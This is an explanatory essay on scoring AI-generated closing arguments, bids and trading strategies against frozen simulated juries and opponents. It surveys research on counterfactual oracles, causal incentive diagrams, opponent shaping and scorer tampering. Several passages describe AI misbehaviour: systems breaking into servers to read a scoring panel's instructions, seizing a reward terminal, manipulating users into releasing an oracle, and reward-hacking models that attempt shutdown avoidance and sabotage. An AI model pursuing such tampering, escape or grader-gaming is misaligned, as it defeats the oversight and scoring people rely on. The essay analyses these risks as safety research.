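# Scoring competitive AI outputs against fixed simulated opponents and evaluators

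## What does it mean to score a competitive output against a fixed stand-in?

A competitive output is a text, move or decision whose worth depends on how other people respond to it, such as a closing argument, bid, trading strategy or negotiating offer. Developers who train an AI system to produce such outputs need to score each attempt. They can release the output and wait for the verdict or the trading profit, or they can score it against simulated jurors, rivals or traders that are fixed in advance.

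Suppose a defence firm has a language model draft closing arguments. Before the model writes anything, the firm sets up twelve simulated jurors, each a copy of another language model with a written profile giving an age, occupation and political leaning. Every draft goes to this panel, each juror votes, and a fixed rule turns the twelve votes into an acquittal or a conviction. Because a language model's answers vary, the firm runs the panel many times and grades the draft by the share of runs that end in acquittal, without using any real verdicts.

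Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, reports that some lawyers have started to hold mock trials before simulated juries and revise what they will tell the real jury. Wu's own test set, JuryBench, has a similar design. It contains 500 invented criminal cases and twelve juror profiles that range from very conservative to very liberal. Twenty language models play the jurors, and each juror decides alone. The speeches are defendants' statements, not closing arguments.

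### Objectives about the output and objectives about the world

The firm's grade is an **output-directed objective**, meaning its score depends only on properties of the output, and the output's real effects cannot change the procedure that computes it. If the firm had graded drafts by what actual juries decided, it would have used a **world-directed objective**, whose score depends on what happens in the world after the output is released. The simulated acquittal rate is a property of the text, like its word count, and anyone with the text and the frozen panel can compute it. A bribed juror or a well-timed news story might raise the real acquittal rate but would not change the grade.

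The distinction bears on an old proposal for making capable AI safe. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that the institute had overlooked the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given an existing data set. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the calculation to a user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one. He argued that it would not trick the driver, because doing so would not increase any quantity it maximises. A tool also works from a fixed data set. If more data would help, the tool reports this and people collect it, though the tool might take a few simple actions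 approved in advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that still has to be turned into a specification. A planning program shows its output on a monitor and optimises some criterion, which can cover the monitor, the people looking at it, the rest of the world, or a mixture. Problems arise when the criterion covers the people, as in an example he borrows from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the system answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a question-answering system might do better by manipulating users into asking easy questions, or by making the world simpler and easier to predict.

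All of these failures require a criterion that depends on the output's consequences. An output-directed objective is an attempt to write a criterion that depends only on the output itself. It may not remove every incentive to influence real people, partly because the definition describes the score, not what a trained system ends up pursuing.

Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players that make identical moves in the ordinary game. One searches ahead for the best move, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, only the searching player adjusts. Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed when one can predict its behaviour in new situations by assuming that it pursues some goal. Similarly, two drafting systems that produce the same closing arguments would get the same grades,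 whatever each would do outside the task. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they think rivals make it harder. When two mice are after one piece of cheese, a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. A definition that refers to the scoring procedure avoids this dispute, since developers can read the procedure.

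Some researchers still propose the tool idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would build theories of the world and assign probabilities to answers to questions, but would not act to bring its environment closer to a state it prefers.

Competitive tasks are the hard case for all such designs. A route planner works because its data contain most of what makes a route good. The map gives the distances, and one driver's choice hardly alters the traffic. A closing argument is harder to score because no data set lists the worth of an argument that nobody has delivered yet. In the sketch of a tool AI that Yudkowsky quotes from Karnofsky, a prediction function works out the outcome of each possible action from fixed data, and a utility function then scores that outcome. For a closing argument, the prediction function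 would have to contain a simulated jury. That jury is a **stand-in**, which is a simulated opponent, audience, judge or market used for scoring in place of the real one. The usefulness of the whole design depends on how good the stand-in is.

### The score, the real value and the gap between them

Write o for the output and u for the payoff, here 1 for an acquittal and 0 for a conviction. Let R_t(o) be the real response at time t, counted from the output's first use. The real value of the output is its expected payoff given that response:

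V_t(o) = E[u(o, R_t(o))]

The score puts the stand-in b in place of the real response:

S(o) = E[u(o, b(o))], with b fixed before o is produced.

Both lines use the same payoff function and differ only in the source of the response. Since b takes o as its input, a fixed stand-in can still react. For example, simulated jurors may acquit after one draft and convict after another, but the rule that turns drafts into votes stays fixed.

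The difference between value and score splits into two parts:

V_t − S = (V_0 − S) + (V_t − V_0)

V_0 − S is the stand-in's initial error, which arises because real jurors respond differently from simulated ones even on the day the argument is new. V_t − V_0 is the change after that day. R_0 already includes opponents' ordinary reactions, such as a rebuttal a prosecutor improvises the same afternoon. R_t includes the response of a prosecutor who has met the argument in ten earlier trials and comes prepared.

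Some invented numbers show why the two parts need separate treatment. The firm has two drafts for self-defence cases. Draft A centres on a startling reconstruction of the struggle, and draft B plainly explains the gaps in the evidence to the jury. The values are chances of acquittal, and V_t is the chance after a year of regular use.

| | S | V_0 | V_t | V_0 − S | V_t − V_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
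| Draft A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Draft B | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The panel prefers A by eight points. On first use, A leads by only two. After a year, prosecutors have a counter-demonstration ready for A's reconstruction, while B gives them little to prepare for, and B leads by fifteen points. A better panel could have corrected the 0.10 error, but even a perfect imitation of today's jurors and prosecutors would not have revealed the later change of 0.20, because in this example the people responsible for it had not yet changed. For an argument that one lawyer delivers once, only V_0 matters. The later change matters when a firm reuses the draft, or when one AI system writes similar closings for hundreds of defendants.

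Suppose also that the firm's old closing wins 50% of the time both before the panel and in court. **Transfer** is the fraction of a gain measured against the stand-in that remains against the real counterpart. Draft A gains 20 points on the panel and 10 in court at first use, so its transfer is one half. Draft B gains 12 and 8, so its transfer is two thirds. **Simulator exploitation** is scoring well through a flaw in the stand-in that the real counterpart does not share. This would be the case if some of A's lead came from a stock phrase that sways the simulated jurors but not real ones. **Adaptation loss** is the fall in value caused by real opponents changing their behaviour after the output is used. For A it is the whole 0.20, assuming nothing else changed. In real data, V_t − V_0 would also include the effects of new statutes, new judges and shifts in public mood.

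A score depends on the stand-in that produced it. In JuryBench, Wu had simulated jurors decide the same cases with and without the defendant's statement, on a severity scale from 0 to 15. With Gemini 3 Flash as the juror model, the statements lowered severity by 0.55 points on average, and with Qwen3 they raised it by 0.59. A drafting system trained on the Gemini panel would learn to submit a statement, while one trained on the Qwen3 panel might learn not to.

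Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020) examines a problem in machine-learning theory closely related to the two-part gap, in which using a model changes the data on which it is then judged. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), gives the example of a credit-scoring model that leads customers to change their finances to suit it. The 2020 paper defines a "decoupled" risk, the average loss of one model on the data produced by deploying another. Scoring against a fixed stand-in similarly holds the source of the responses constant while varying what is evaluated.

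A review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), writes a model's full risk as its risk under current conditions plus the change caused by its own deployment. A model can lower its full risk through ordinary learning, which reduces the risk under current conditions, or through what the review calls steering, which means pushing people towards behaviour that lowers the model's risk. Opponents will usually make V_t − V_0 negative, but steering can make it positive, as it would if a law firm's publicity made the whole county more receptive to self-defence claims. The score S leaves out the change in either direction. That is desirable for safety, because a drafting system should not be rewarded for reshaping the jury pool. But it makes S a worse forecast of value, since S also misses the effect of prosecutors who have prepared. The review's formula has no counterpart to V_0 − S,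 because it uses actual current conditions rather than a simulation of them.

### Recorded, fixed-policy and learning stand-ins

Stand-ins differ in how much they respond to the output. A **recorded stand-in** is past behaviour played back unchanged. A **fixed-policy stand-in** is a frozen model or rule that reacts to the output but never learns from it. A **learning stand-in** adjusts its strategy to the output inside the simulation.

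In court, a recorded stand-in could be the transcript of a prosecutor's closing from an earlier trial, which a new defence speech must answer but cannot change. JuryBench's jurors are fixed-policy stand-ins. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) simulates a Chinese civil court, built from the complaints and defence statements of 1,000 real cases, in which two lawyer agents argue each case before a judge agent. The judge's output depends only on the current state of the proceedings. A lawyer's output also depends on a store of statutes, debating experience and past cases, which the system updates after every verdict, partly from what the opposing lawyer did. So for either lawyer, the judge is a fixed-policy stand-in and opposing counsel is a learning one.

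Games provide clearer examples. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 hand-written programs that play matches of 1,000 throws. One of them, PIBOT, takes its throws from the digits of pi. Its throws are scripted rather than recorded from past play, but the two are equivalent for scoring because the other player can't affect either. COPYBOT reacts by a fixed rule, throwing whatever beats its opponent's last throw. The researchers also trained agents against separate copies of the same type. Both sides changed during training, so each copy was a learning stand-in for the other.

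IOCAINEBOT, the winner of an early competition, is harder to classify. It keeps several predictions about its opponent, derives counter-strategies from each, and plays whichever would have done best so far. If the output under test is a strategy for a whole match, IOCAINEBOT adjusts to it and so counts as learning. But its programmer fixed the rule for adjusting beforehand, and the program carries nothing over between matches. For a learning stand-in, b therefore denotes the learning rule and its starting point, both fixed before o exists.

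In game theory, a **best response** is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. **Exploitability** is how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent playing a best response to it. ROCKBOT, another of the 43, always throws rock, so the best response is to throw paper every time, which wins all 1,000 throws. Since the game's value is zero, ROCKBOT's exploitability is 1,000. A strategy that picks at random with equal odds has an exploitability of zero.

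*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a market simulator that can work in two ways. The first, Market Replay, replays the orders recorded on a historical day. Even if the strategy being tested places a very large buy order, the orders that follow are still the ones traders sent that day, so the replay cannot show how real sellers would have reacted. The second fills the market with background trading agents that take the current price into account, so the market does respond to the strategy, though it is unclear how realistic that market is. These agents are fixed-policy stand-ins as long as their rules stay the same, but they would be learning stand-ins if they refitted their rules each simulated evening to the trades of the strategy being tested.

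### Training, choosing and testing

Developers can use the same stand-in to train a system, choose among its outputs or test it, and these uses put very different amounts of pressure on the stand-in's flaws. In training, the scores change the system over thousands or millions of attempts, so it can learn any habit that the stand-in wrongly rewards. In choosing, the firm has the system write fifty closings, scores them all and keeps the best, without changing the system. In testing, the firm scores a finished output to find out how good it is, and the score doesn't affect the output.

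Even choosing the highest-scoring draft inflates its score. Suppose all fifty drafts have the same real value of 0.55, and the panel's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The best of fifty such scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft will score around 0.66. The panel is unbiased, but the score of the draft the firm keeps is about 0.11 too high. A second panel with unrelated errors would on average score the same draft at 0.55. A **held-out stand-in**, which is used only to test the result and not for training or choosing, avoids this inflation.

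The rock-paper-scissors programs show how much familiar opponents can inflate a score. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict throws in games among 30 of the 43 programs, picked at random, and repeated this with ten different splits. The network predicted 69.1% of throws correctly in games among the programs it had trained on and 55.7% in games among the rest. Random guessing gets a third right, so much of what the network learned carried over to the unfamiliar programs, but a developer who tested it only on the familiar ones would have overestimated its accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

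Keeping a stand-in out of training helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the models used in training. In AgentCourt, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to build every agent and to judge the lawyers' performance automatically. The test could therefore miss a bias toward some style of argument that the agents picked up from the model. The team also had practising lawyers, who don't share the model's biases, assess 40 cases.

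## Does scoring inside a simulation remove the incentive to influence real opponents?

The law firm's drafting system gets no credit for changing a real juror's mind, because a frozen panel of simulated jurors grades it. This is true of the objective, provided the developers meet three conditions. It is less certain that a trained system will behave accordingly, since training may produce a system that pursues something other than its score.

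### The argument as a diagram

A **causal influence diagram** is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects, and special symbols mark a system's decisions and its utility, the quantity it maximises. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proved that a system making a single decision can gain from control over a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the utility. The chain must remain after deleting any arrow that brings the system information it has no use for. The system must also be able to affect the variable, so the criterion in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) requires a chain from the decision through the variable to the utility. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the same criterion.

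If the firm grades drafts by real verdicts, the diagram has one chain:

draft → real jurors → verdict → score

If it grades them by the panel, there are two:

draft → simulated votes → score

draft → real jurors → verdict

When real verdicts determine the score, the system can gain by influencing the jurors. The simulated panel scores the draft without using the real verdict, so although the draft may still affect the real jurors, and through them the newspapers and the prosecutors' next case, none of this changes the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same structure in ordinary supervised learning, where the correct labels don't depend on the system's answers.

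Without a causal chain there can be no incentive, however strong the individual causes are, but the presence of a chain shows only that an incentive is possible. All of this depends on the diagram being correct. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives examples where two diagrams represent the same situation, but only the one with the full causal structure shows the incentives correctly. Each of the firm's three conditions keeps an arrow out of the true diagram.

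- **The developers fix the stand-in first.** Suppose the firm refits its panel every month on recent verdicts. January's drafts affect January's verdicts, which affect February's panel and so February's scores. A system trained to maximise its total over both months could gain by changing how real jurors react in January. (Whether developers can update a stand-in without this effect is the question of a later section.)
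- **The score is final before release.** If a partner marks down drafts that lost in court, the verdict affects the score. Deleting the losing drafts from the training data has much the same effect, even though nobody edits a score.
- **The scoring machine is isolated.** Simulated jurors with frozen parameters but live web search could read news coverage of a trial in which a lawyer used the draft. The draft should reach the machine only as text to judge, and its later effects should not reach the machine at all.

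Even when the opponents are simulated, the raters may be real people. If practising lawyers grade drafts and their grades feed into training, the system can gain by misleading those lawyers.

A broken condition may not cause visible problems for a while. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which studies systems that change the population they make predictions about, calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were absent. Changing the algorithm or training regime can reveal the incentive. The firm with the monthly panel might see nothing odd while it trains on one draft at a time, then see the problem after switching to a method that rewards results over a year.

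The diagram also leaves two incentives in place. The system still gains from any text that sways the simulated jurors, including deceptive text, which may also work on real people. It also gains from information about the jurors. Everitt and Ortega's paper has a companion test for what a system would benefit from knowing. The panel's instructions meet it, and so do the attitudes of the real jurors on whom the firm modelled the panel. The paper compares gaining such information to peeking at an opponent's cards in poker. A drafting system with internet access could do better by searching for the panel's instructions before it submits anything, so the system has to be isolated while it works as well as during scoring.

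### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

An earlier proposal instead prevents the AI's output from affecting the world. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, giving it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle would give that answer. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer removes this incentive, but also leaves it no reason to answer well.

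Their **counterfactual oracle** avoids this problem by earning a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the oracle must predict F, a company's share price in three months.

1. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random event E, called an erasure, happens with some small probability.
3. If E happens, an automated system hides the answer from everyone, waits three months, records the price and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.
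4. If E does not happen, the oracle gets zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore R' = I_E R, where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not. With squared error as the measure of closeness, the expected reward is

E[R'] = −P(E) · E[(F − o)² | E]

The oracle cannot change P(E), the probability that nobody reads its forecast, so its best answer is o = E[F | E], the expected price given that nobody reads the forecast. It cannot improve its score by moving the price to match its forecast, because it is scored only when the forecast has no readers. An answer that would trick readers into releasing the oracle earns zero whenever they read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke add the condition that the oracle cannot manipulate the automated system that checks its answers.

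One experiment used 26 fictional companies whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a prediction. When people saw one, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A small neural network was trained only on cases where the prediction was erased and nobody saw it. Its error on those cases fell to zero, but its error on predictions that people read did not. For example, if a company would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, which would raise the profit to exactly 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

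Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse a version in which a biased coin chooses between two modes. In read mode, the reward is always zero, so the diagram has no arrow into the reward and the system gains nothing by influencing the world. In reward mode, the world affects the reward, but nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The system therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world in the same mode. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the same idea as one diagram with two copies of the world, where the reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer.

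The oracle design hides the output and takes the score from real events. It can score a share price forecast, because the price exists whether or not anyone reads the forecast, but it cannot grade a closing argument, because an argument that no juror hears gets no verdict. The stand-in design uses a simulated audience. It can release every output because the score comes from simulated events.

The oracle's score comes from reality, so it has no counterpart to V_0 − S, the initial error of a simulated jury. But the oracle learns only from the rare erased cases, each of which may take months to resolve, while a simulated jury can grade thousands of drafts in a day. Both designs leave out V_t − V_0, the change as people respond to the output over time. The gap between the oracle's 6 and the actual 7.8 is an example of this change.

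Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe how a second system can undo the protection. If users respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the first may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

### Planning in a world that is wrong on purpose

Erasures have to happen in reality, so users sometimes go without an answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) simulates them instead. Its designs separate a "learning world", where the agent acts and gathers observations, from a "planning world", a model that differs from reality in ways the designers choose. The agent finds the action that would earn the most reward in the planning world, then performs it in the real world.

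Suppose an agent makes paperclips and reads its reward function from an input terminal, so that people can correct mistakes. If it plans with an accurate model, it will take over the terminal, because typing in a new reward function that gives 10^10000 at the next step yields more reward than making ten paperclips. Holtman redraws the planning world so that all rewards depend on the terminal's initial setting. Taking over the terminal adds no reward in that world, so the agent makes paperclips. He calls an agent "indifferent" to a variable when controlling it would make no difference to expected utility. An agent is sure to be indifferent if the causal diagram has no chain of arrows from its actions through the variable to its rewards.

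Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle has a planning world in which people always see a blank screen, while real people read every answer. The system must predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, but its records may contain no such event. Holtman suggests that it could instead use records of people reading answers to unrelated questions, which would have told them as little as a blank screen.

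A fixed stand-in closely resembles a planning world, since the system's output is the one that does best in a deliberately incomplete model. But Holtman's agent keeps rebuilding its model from new observations, and its designers remove only the causal arrows that worry them. The agent's goal still concerns the world inside that model, so it has no incentive to influence the terminal's signal but might still melt the terminal down to make more paperclips. Holtman would put the terminal far from the factory and keep a cheaper supply of scrap metal close by. The firm's panel contains only jurors and nobody updates it, which leaves less room for such side effects, but the panel can go out of date.

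Holtman's agent also plans explicitly, and its designers write down which arrows to remove. A language model trained against a panel has no planning world that its developers can edit this way. They know which drafts training rewarded and have to infer from that what the model learned.

### Why a frozen opponent gives nothing to steer

**Opponent shaping** means acting so as to change how another player learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for it known as LOLA, and its formula shows what freezing an opponent removes. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of two players, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent as a fixed part of the surroundings. A LOLA learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the opponent's next learning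 step. If that step is η∇₂V₂, where η is its size, the LOLA learner's own update is approximately

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is the size of its own step. The left-hand term is ordinary learning. The right-hand term combines how much the player's payoff depends on the opponent's parameters with how far the player can bend the opponent's next step. Freezing the opponent sets η to zero, and the whole right-hand term disappears. What remains is the search for a good reply to a strategy that will not change.

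The gain from shaping can be large, and it does not always hurt the opponent. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.99. A LOLA learner facing an ordinary one averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54, so both gained. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.04.

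LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) notes that this makes the method inconsistent against any other kind of opponent, including another LOLA learner. *LOQA* (2024) lists several successors meant to fix this and other faults. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) needs no access to the opponent's parameters. It treats each episode as one move in a larger game, with the opponent learning between moves, and trains a policy to do well over the larger game. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), this method earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation against every opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, and rediscovered a known extortion strategy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) builds on a simplified version of the method.

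Language models can also do this. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, play 20-round games. One copy updated its parameters after every game. The other, the shaper, updated only after each series of five games and aimed to maximize its total reward over the series. One of the games was matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two ordinary learners averaged close to zero, as they would by playing at random. The shaper averaged 0.99 per round out of a possible 1, and its opponent averaged −0.99. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has a different payoff scale, the shaper averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, while two ordinary learners averaged 1 each. These results show that shaping is possible, but they come from one small model and simple games with two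 moves per player, so they give little indication of how well shaping would work in a negotiation.

The matching-pennies result also shows why developers have to freeze an opponent before the system under training has had any influence on it. No strategy can beat a random player on average, so the shaper's 0.99 must have come from an opponent that had learned to play predictably. The researchers measured that advantage after training had ended. If a developer froze the opponent at that point, it would keep that weakness, and anyone who knew the pattern would go on scoring highly against it.

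Freezing the simulated opponent's parameters may not be enough either. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, a family that includes language models, against varied co-players. The models learned to adapt within a single episode, using only what had happened so far, and this made them vulnerable to extortion. When both sides could exploit each other, the pressure led them to cooperate. A simulated buyer with frozen parameters may likewise adjust its demands during a ten-round negotiation, and a seller can profit by steering those adjustments. The score still depends only on the simulated negotiation, so it remains output-directed if the developers clear the buyer's memory before each new output. But training then rewards the seller for steering, a skill that may also work on real buyers.

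### The scorer as a target

The simplest version of the diagram leaves out the fact that a program running on a physical computer produces the score. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues redraw the standard diagram of reinforcement learning with the reward function as a part of the world that can change, and the new diagram shows an incentive to change it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves in Super Mario made the game run arbitrary code. In principle, a system could use a flaw like this to rewrite its own score.

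Suppose the drafting system has network access, and an outside company keeps the simulated jurors' instructions on its own servers. Reading those instructions would help the system choose a high-scoring draft. An objective that doesn't reward influence over real opponents could therefore still lead the system to break into real computers.

One way Holtman suggests to make tampering unattractive is to cap the reward. A panel's acquittal rate cannot exceed 1, so tampering can add at most 0.30 to a draft that would otherwise score 0.70, as long as the software rejects impossible values. Another is to put sensors around the scoring machine and penalise any breach. If the penalty is 200 times the most the agent could earn, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection is not worth trying. This calculation assumes that the agent's model of the sensors is roughly right, and Holtman says that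 none of the available techniques can provably eliminate the remaining risk.

Isolation is easier for some outputs than for others. Developers can train a system to write closing arguments without giving it any tools, and pass the finished text to a separate machine. A trading strategy is often a program, and the market simulator has to run it to score it. The program could then interfere directly with the scorer, unlike a bid that is just a number.

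### What the system learns to pursue

Even if the developers meet every condition and nobody can interfere with the scorer, the diagram still describes the objective used in training, and predicting behaviour from it requires a further assumption. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system with frozen parameters receives no reward, so its utility is "a kind of fiction", but they explicitly assume that it acts as if it were still optimising the reward from training.

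Early work on goal misgeneralisation showed that this can fail. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still play the game well, but throughout training, reaching the end had earned the same reward as reaching the coin, so it had not been taught to pursue the coin rather than the end.

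The drafting system's goal is ambiguous in a similar way. If the system can only write for the panel, it would produce the same drafts whether its goal was "write text that this panel acquits on" or "get defendants acquitted", so the panel's score can't show which goal it has. If the firm later gives the system email access and a live case, a system with the second goal might contact a witness, even though training never rewarded it for that. Pretraining on human writing could make the second goal more likely, since people who write about closing arguments usually care about the verdict, but this is a guess about what models learn and would need testing.

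In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from exploiting a flawed scorer. They fine-tuned language models on over a thousand examples of gaming the grading of small, harmless tasks such as writing a poem. The models went on to game new tasks and to prefer less knowledgeable graders. One of them, GPT-4.1, also showed unrelated bad behaviour, including attempts to avoid shutdown.

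*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Anthropic's real coding environments. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Framing the cheating as acceptable during training removed most of this other misbehavior, though the model still learned to cheat.

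Neither study used simulated juries or opponents, but both are relevant because every simulation has flaws that training can exploit. A draft that wins through such a flaw gets a misleading score. If rewarding that draft also teaches the model to look for weak graders or undermine oversight, the flaw is a safety problem as well as an accuracy problem, even when the objective gives no incentive to influence real people. The result on framing suggests that part of the damage comes from how the model interprets its own cheating, so developers may be able to reduce the damage without first perfecting the simulator.

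### Harmful outputs that nobody aimed at real people

A score that leaves out effects on real people also leaves out harm to them. Suppose simulated jurors, like some real ones, vote to acquit when a speech hints that a conviction would bring riots. Training will favour speeches with that hint. The system has no incentive to frighten real jurors, but the speech will frighten them anyway, because the simulated jurors imitate them well enough to react to the same words. A more accurate simulation makes this worse. Similarly, a trading strategy tuned on recorded orders could destabilise a real market with trades that had no effect on recorded prices.

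Scoring against a simulated panel can still select a harmful text, but removing the incentive to influence real jurors limits the danger because the system isn't rewarded for further efforts to make the harm happen. If the judge strikes out the passage about riots, a system rewarded for real acquittals might look for another way to get the message to the jurors, while one that pursues only its panel score would gain nothing by doing so.

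Developers have to deal with the text itself by other means. They can subtract points inside the simulation for threats, false statements or breaches of court rules, and a lawyer can reject bad drafts before release, as long as developers don't train the system on those rejections. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a stricter method for oracles, allowing only answers from a list that people have judged safe. This suits a bid chosen from 32 price levels, which carries five bits of information. It cannot work for a speech of several pages, because nobody could check every possible speech in advance. Even with short outputs, answers that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Hundreds of bids from one system could move a market when no single bid could, and scoring each bid separately would not detect this effect.

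## How well do mock juries and simulated audiences predict real people?

To measure a stand-in's initial error, V_0 − S, researchers need to see how the stand-in and real people react to the same output. Courts seldom allow this, because each case goes before one jury that hears one closing argument, and nobody learns how that jury would have responded to a different argument. Much of the evidence on mock juries therefore compares one kind of mock juror with another. The best direct tests come from sales and customer service.

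### Human mock juries

Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond came unusually close to a direct test in *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (1978). At twelve criminal trials in a Chicago federal court, extra "shadow" juries sat in the courtroom and reached their own verdicts. Some consisted of people the lawyers had struck from the real jury by peremptory challenge, which needs no stated reason, and others of people drawn at random from the jury pool. Zeisel and Diamond wanted to know whether such challenges change outcomes, and concluded that they do in some cases.

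The shadow jurors heard the same witnesses as the real jury, which is far more than most mock jurors get. But there were only twelve trials, and even matching verdicts in all of them would be consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, because the shadow jurors were different people, they knew their verdict would not send anyone to prison, and even two real juries might reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

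In a typical mock-jury experiment, participants, many of them students, read a case summary and give a verdict. Brian Bornstein's *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (1999) reviewed twenty years of simulations published in one journal and found few differences between students and other adults, or between written summaries and more lifelike presentations. *Mock Juror Sampling Issues in Jury Simulation Research*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Bornstein and colleagues, pooled 53 studies with 17,716 participants, 40 on criminal cases and 13 on civil cases. Students and non-students did not differ in guilty verdicts, ratings of culpability or damages. They differed in sentencing and in judgments of civil liability, but these effects were small or contradictory.

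This is reassuring for researchers who can only recruit students, but it only compares two groups of mock jurors with each other. If students and other adults both read a short summary and give verdicts that have no consequences, both groups may differ from real jurors in the same way. Bornstein and Sean McCabe reviewed the role of consequences in *Jurors of the Absurd?* (2005). They found few experiments that had varied whether mock jurors believed their verdict would count, and the results were mixed.

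Many simulations also leave out deliberation. Suppose each of twelve jurors independently has a 65% chance of favouring conviction. The panel convicts 79% of the time if a simple majority of seven decides, but less than 1% of the time if the verdict must be unanimous, in which case almost every trial ends without a verdict. Real juries usually reach a verdict because jurors talk and some change their minds. A panel whose members never talk needs a rule for combining their votes instead, and the choice of rule can matter more than the accuracy of the individual jurors.

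### Language models as jurors

The simulated jurors in JuryBench also decide alone, so Wu's results concern individual votes. Several of these results resemble findings from legal psychology. In most of the twenty models, roughly 70% to 80% of decisions stayed the same after the defendant's statement, and Wu cites a recent experiment in which 66% to 75% of human jurors kept their first impression. Simulated jurors with conservative profiles chose more severe charges than those with liberal profiles. Simulated jurors were also more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their politics.

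Reproducing a known tendency is much easier than predicting a verdict. The prompt gives each juror's background and political leaning, so a model trained on text saying that conservative jurors are harsher could reproduce that pattern without being able to predict any particular decision. JuryBench cannot test whether a model can predict verdicts, because its cases are invented and have no real verdicts. Wu invented them because judges write up the facts of real cases after deciding them, which removes much of the uncertainty that existed during the trial, and because public records leave out the jurors' profiles.

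Wu also had twelve Americans without legal training read 25 of the cases, choose a charge or an acquittal, then read the defendant's statement and decide again. The statements raised the severity of their decisions by an average of 0.29 points on the 0-to-15 scale. On the same cases, the statements also raised average severity for sixteen of the twenty models, by as much as 0.92 points for Qwen3. For the other four models, the average effect was the opposite of the effect on people, with severity falling by as much as 0.50 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

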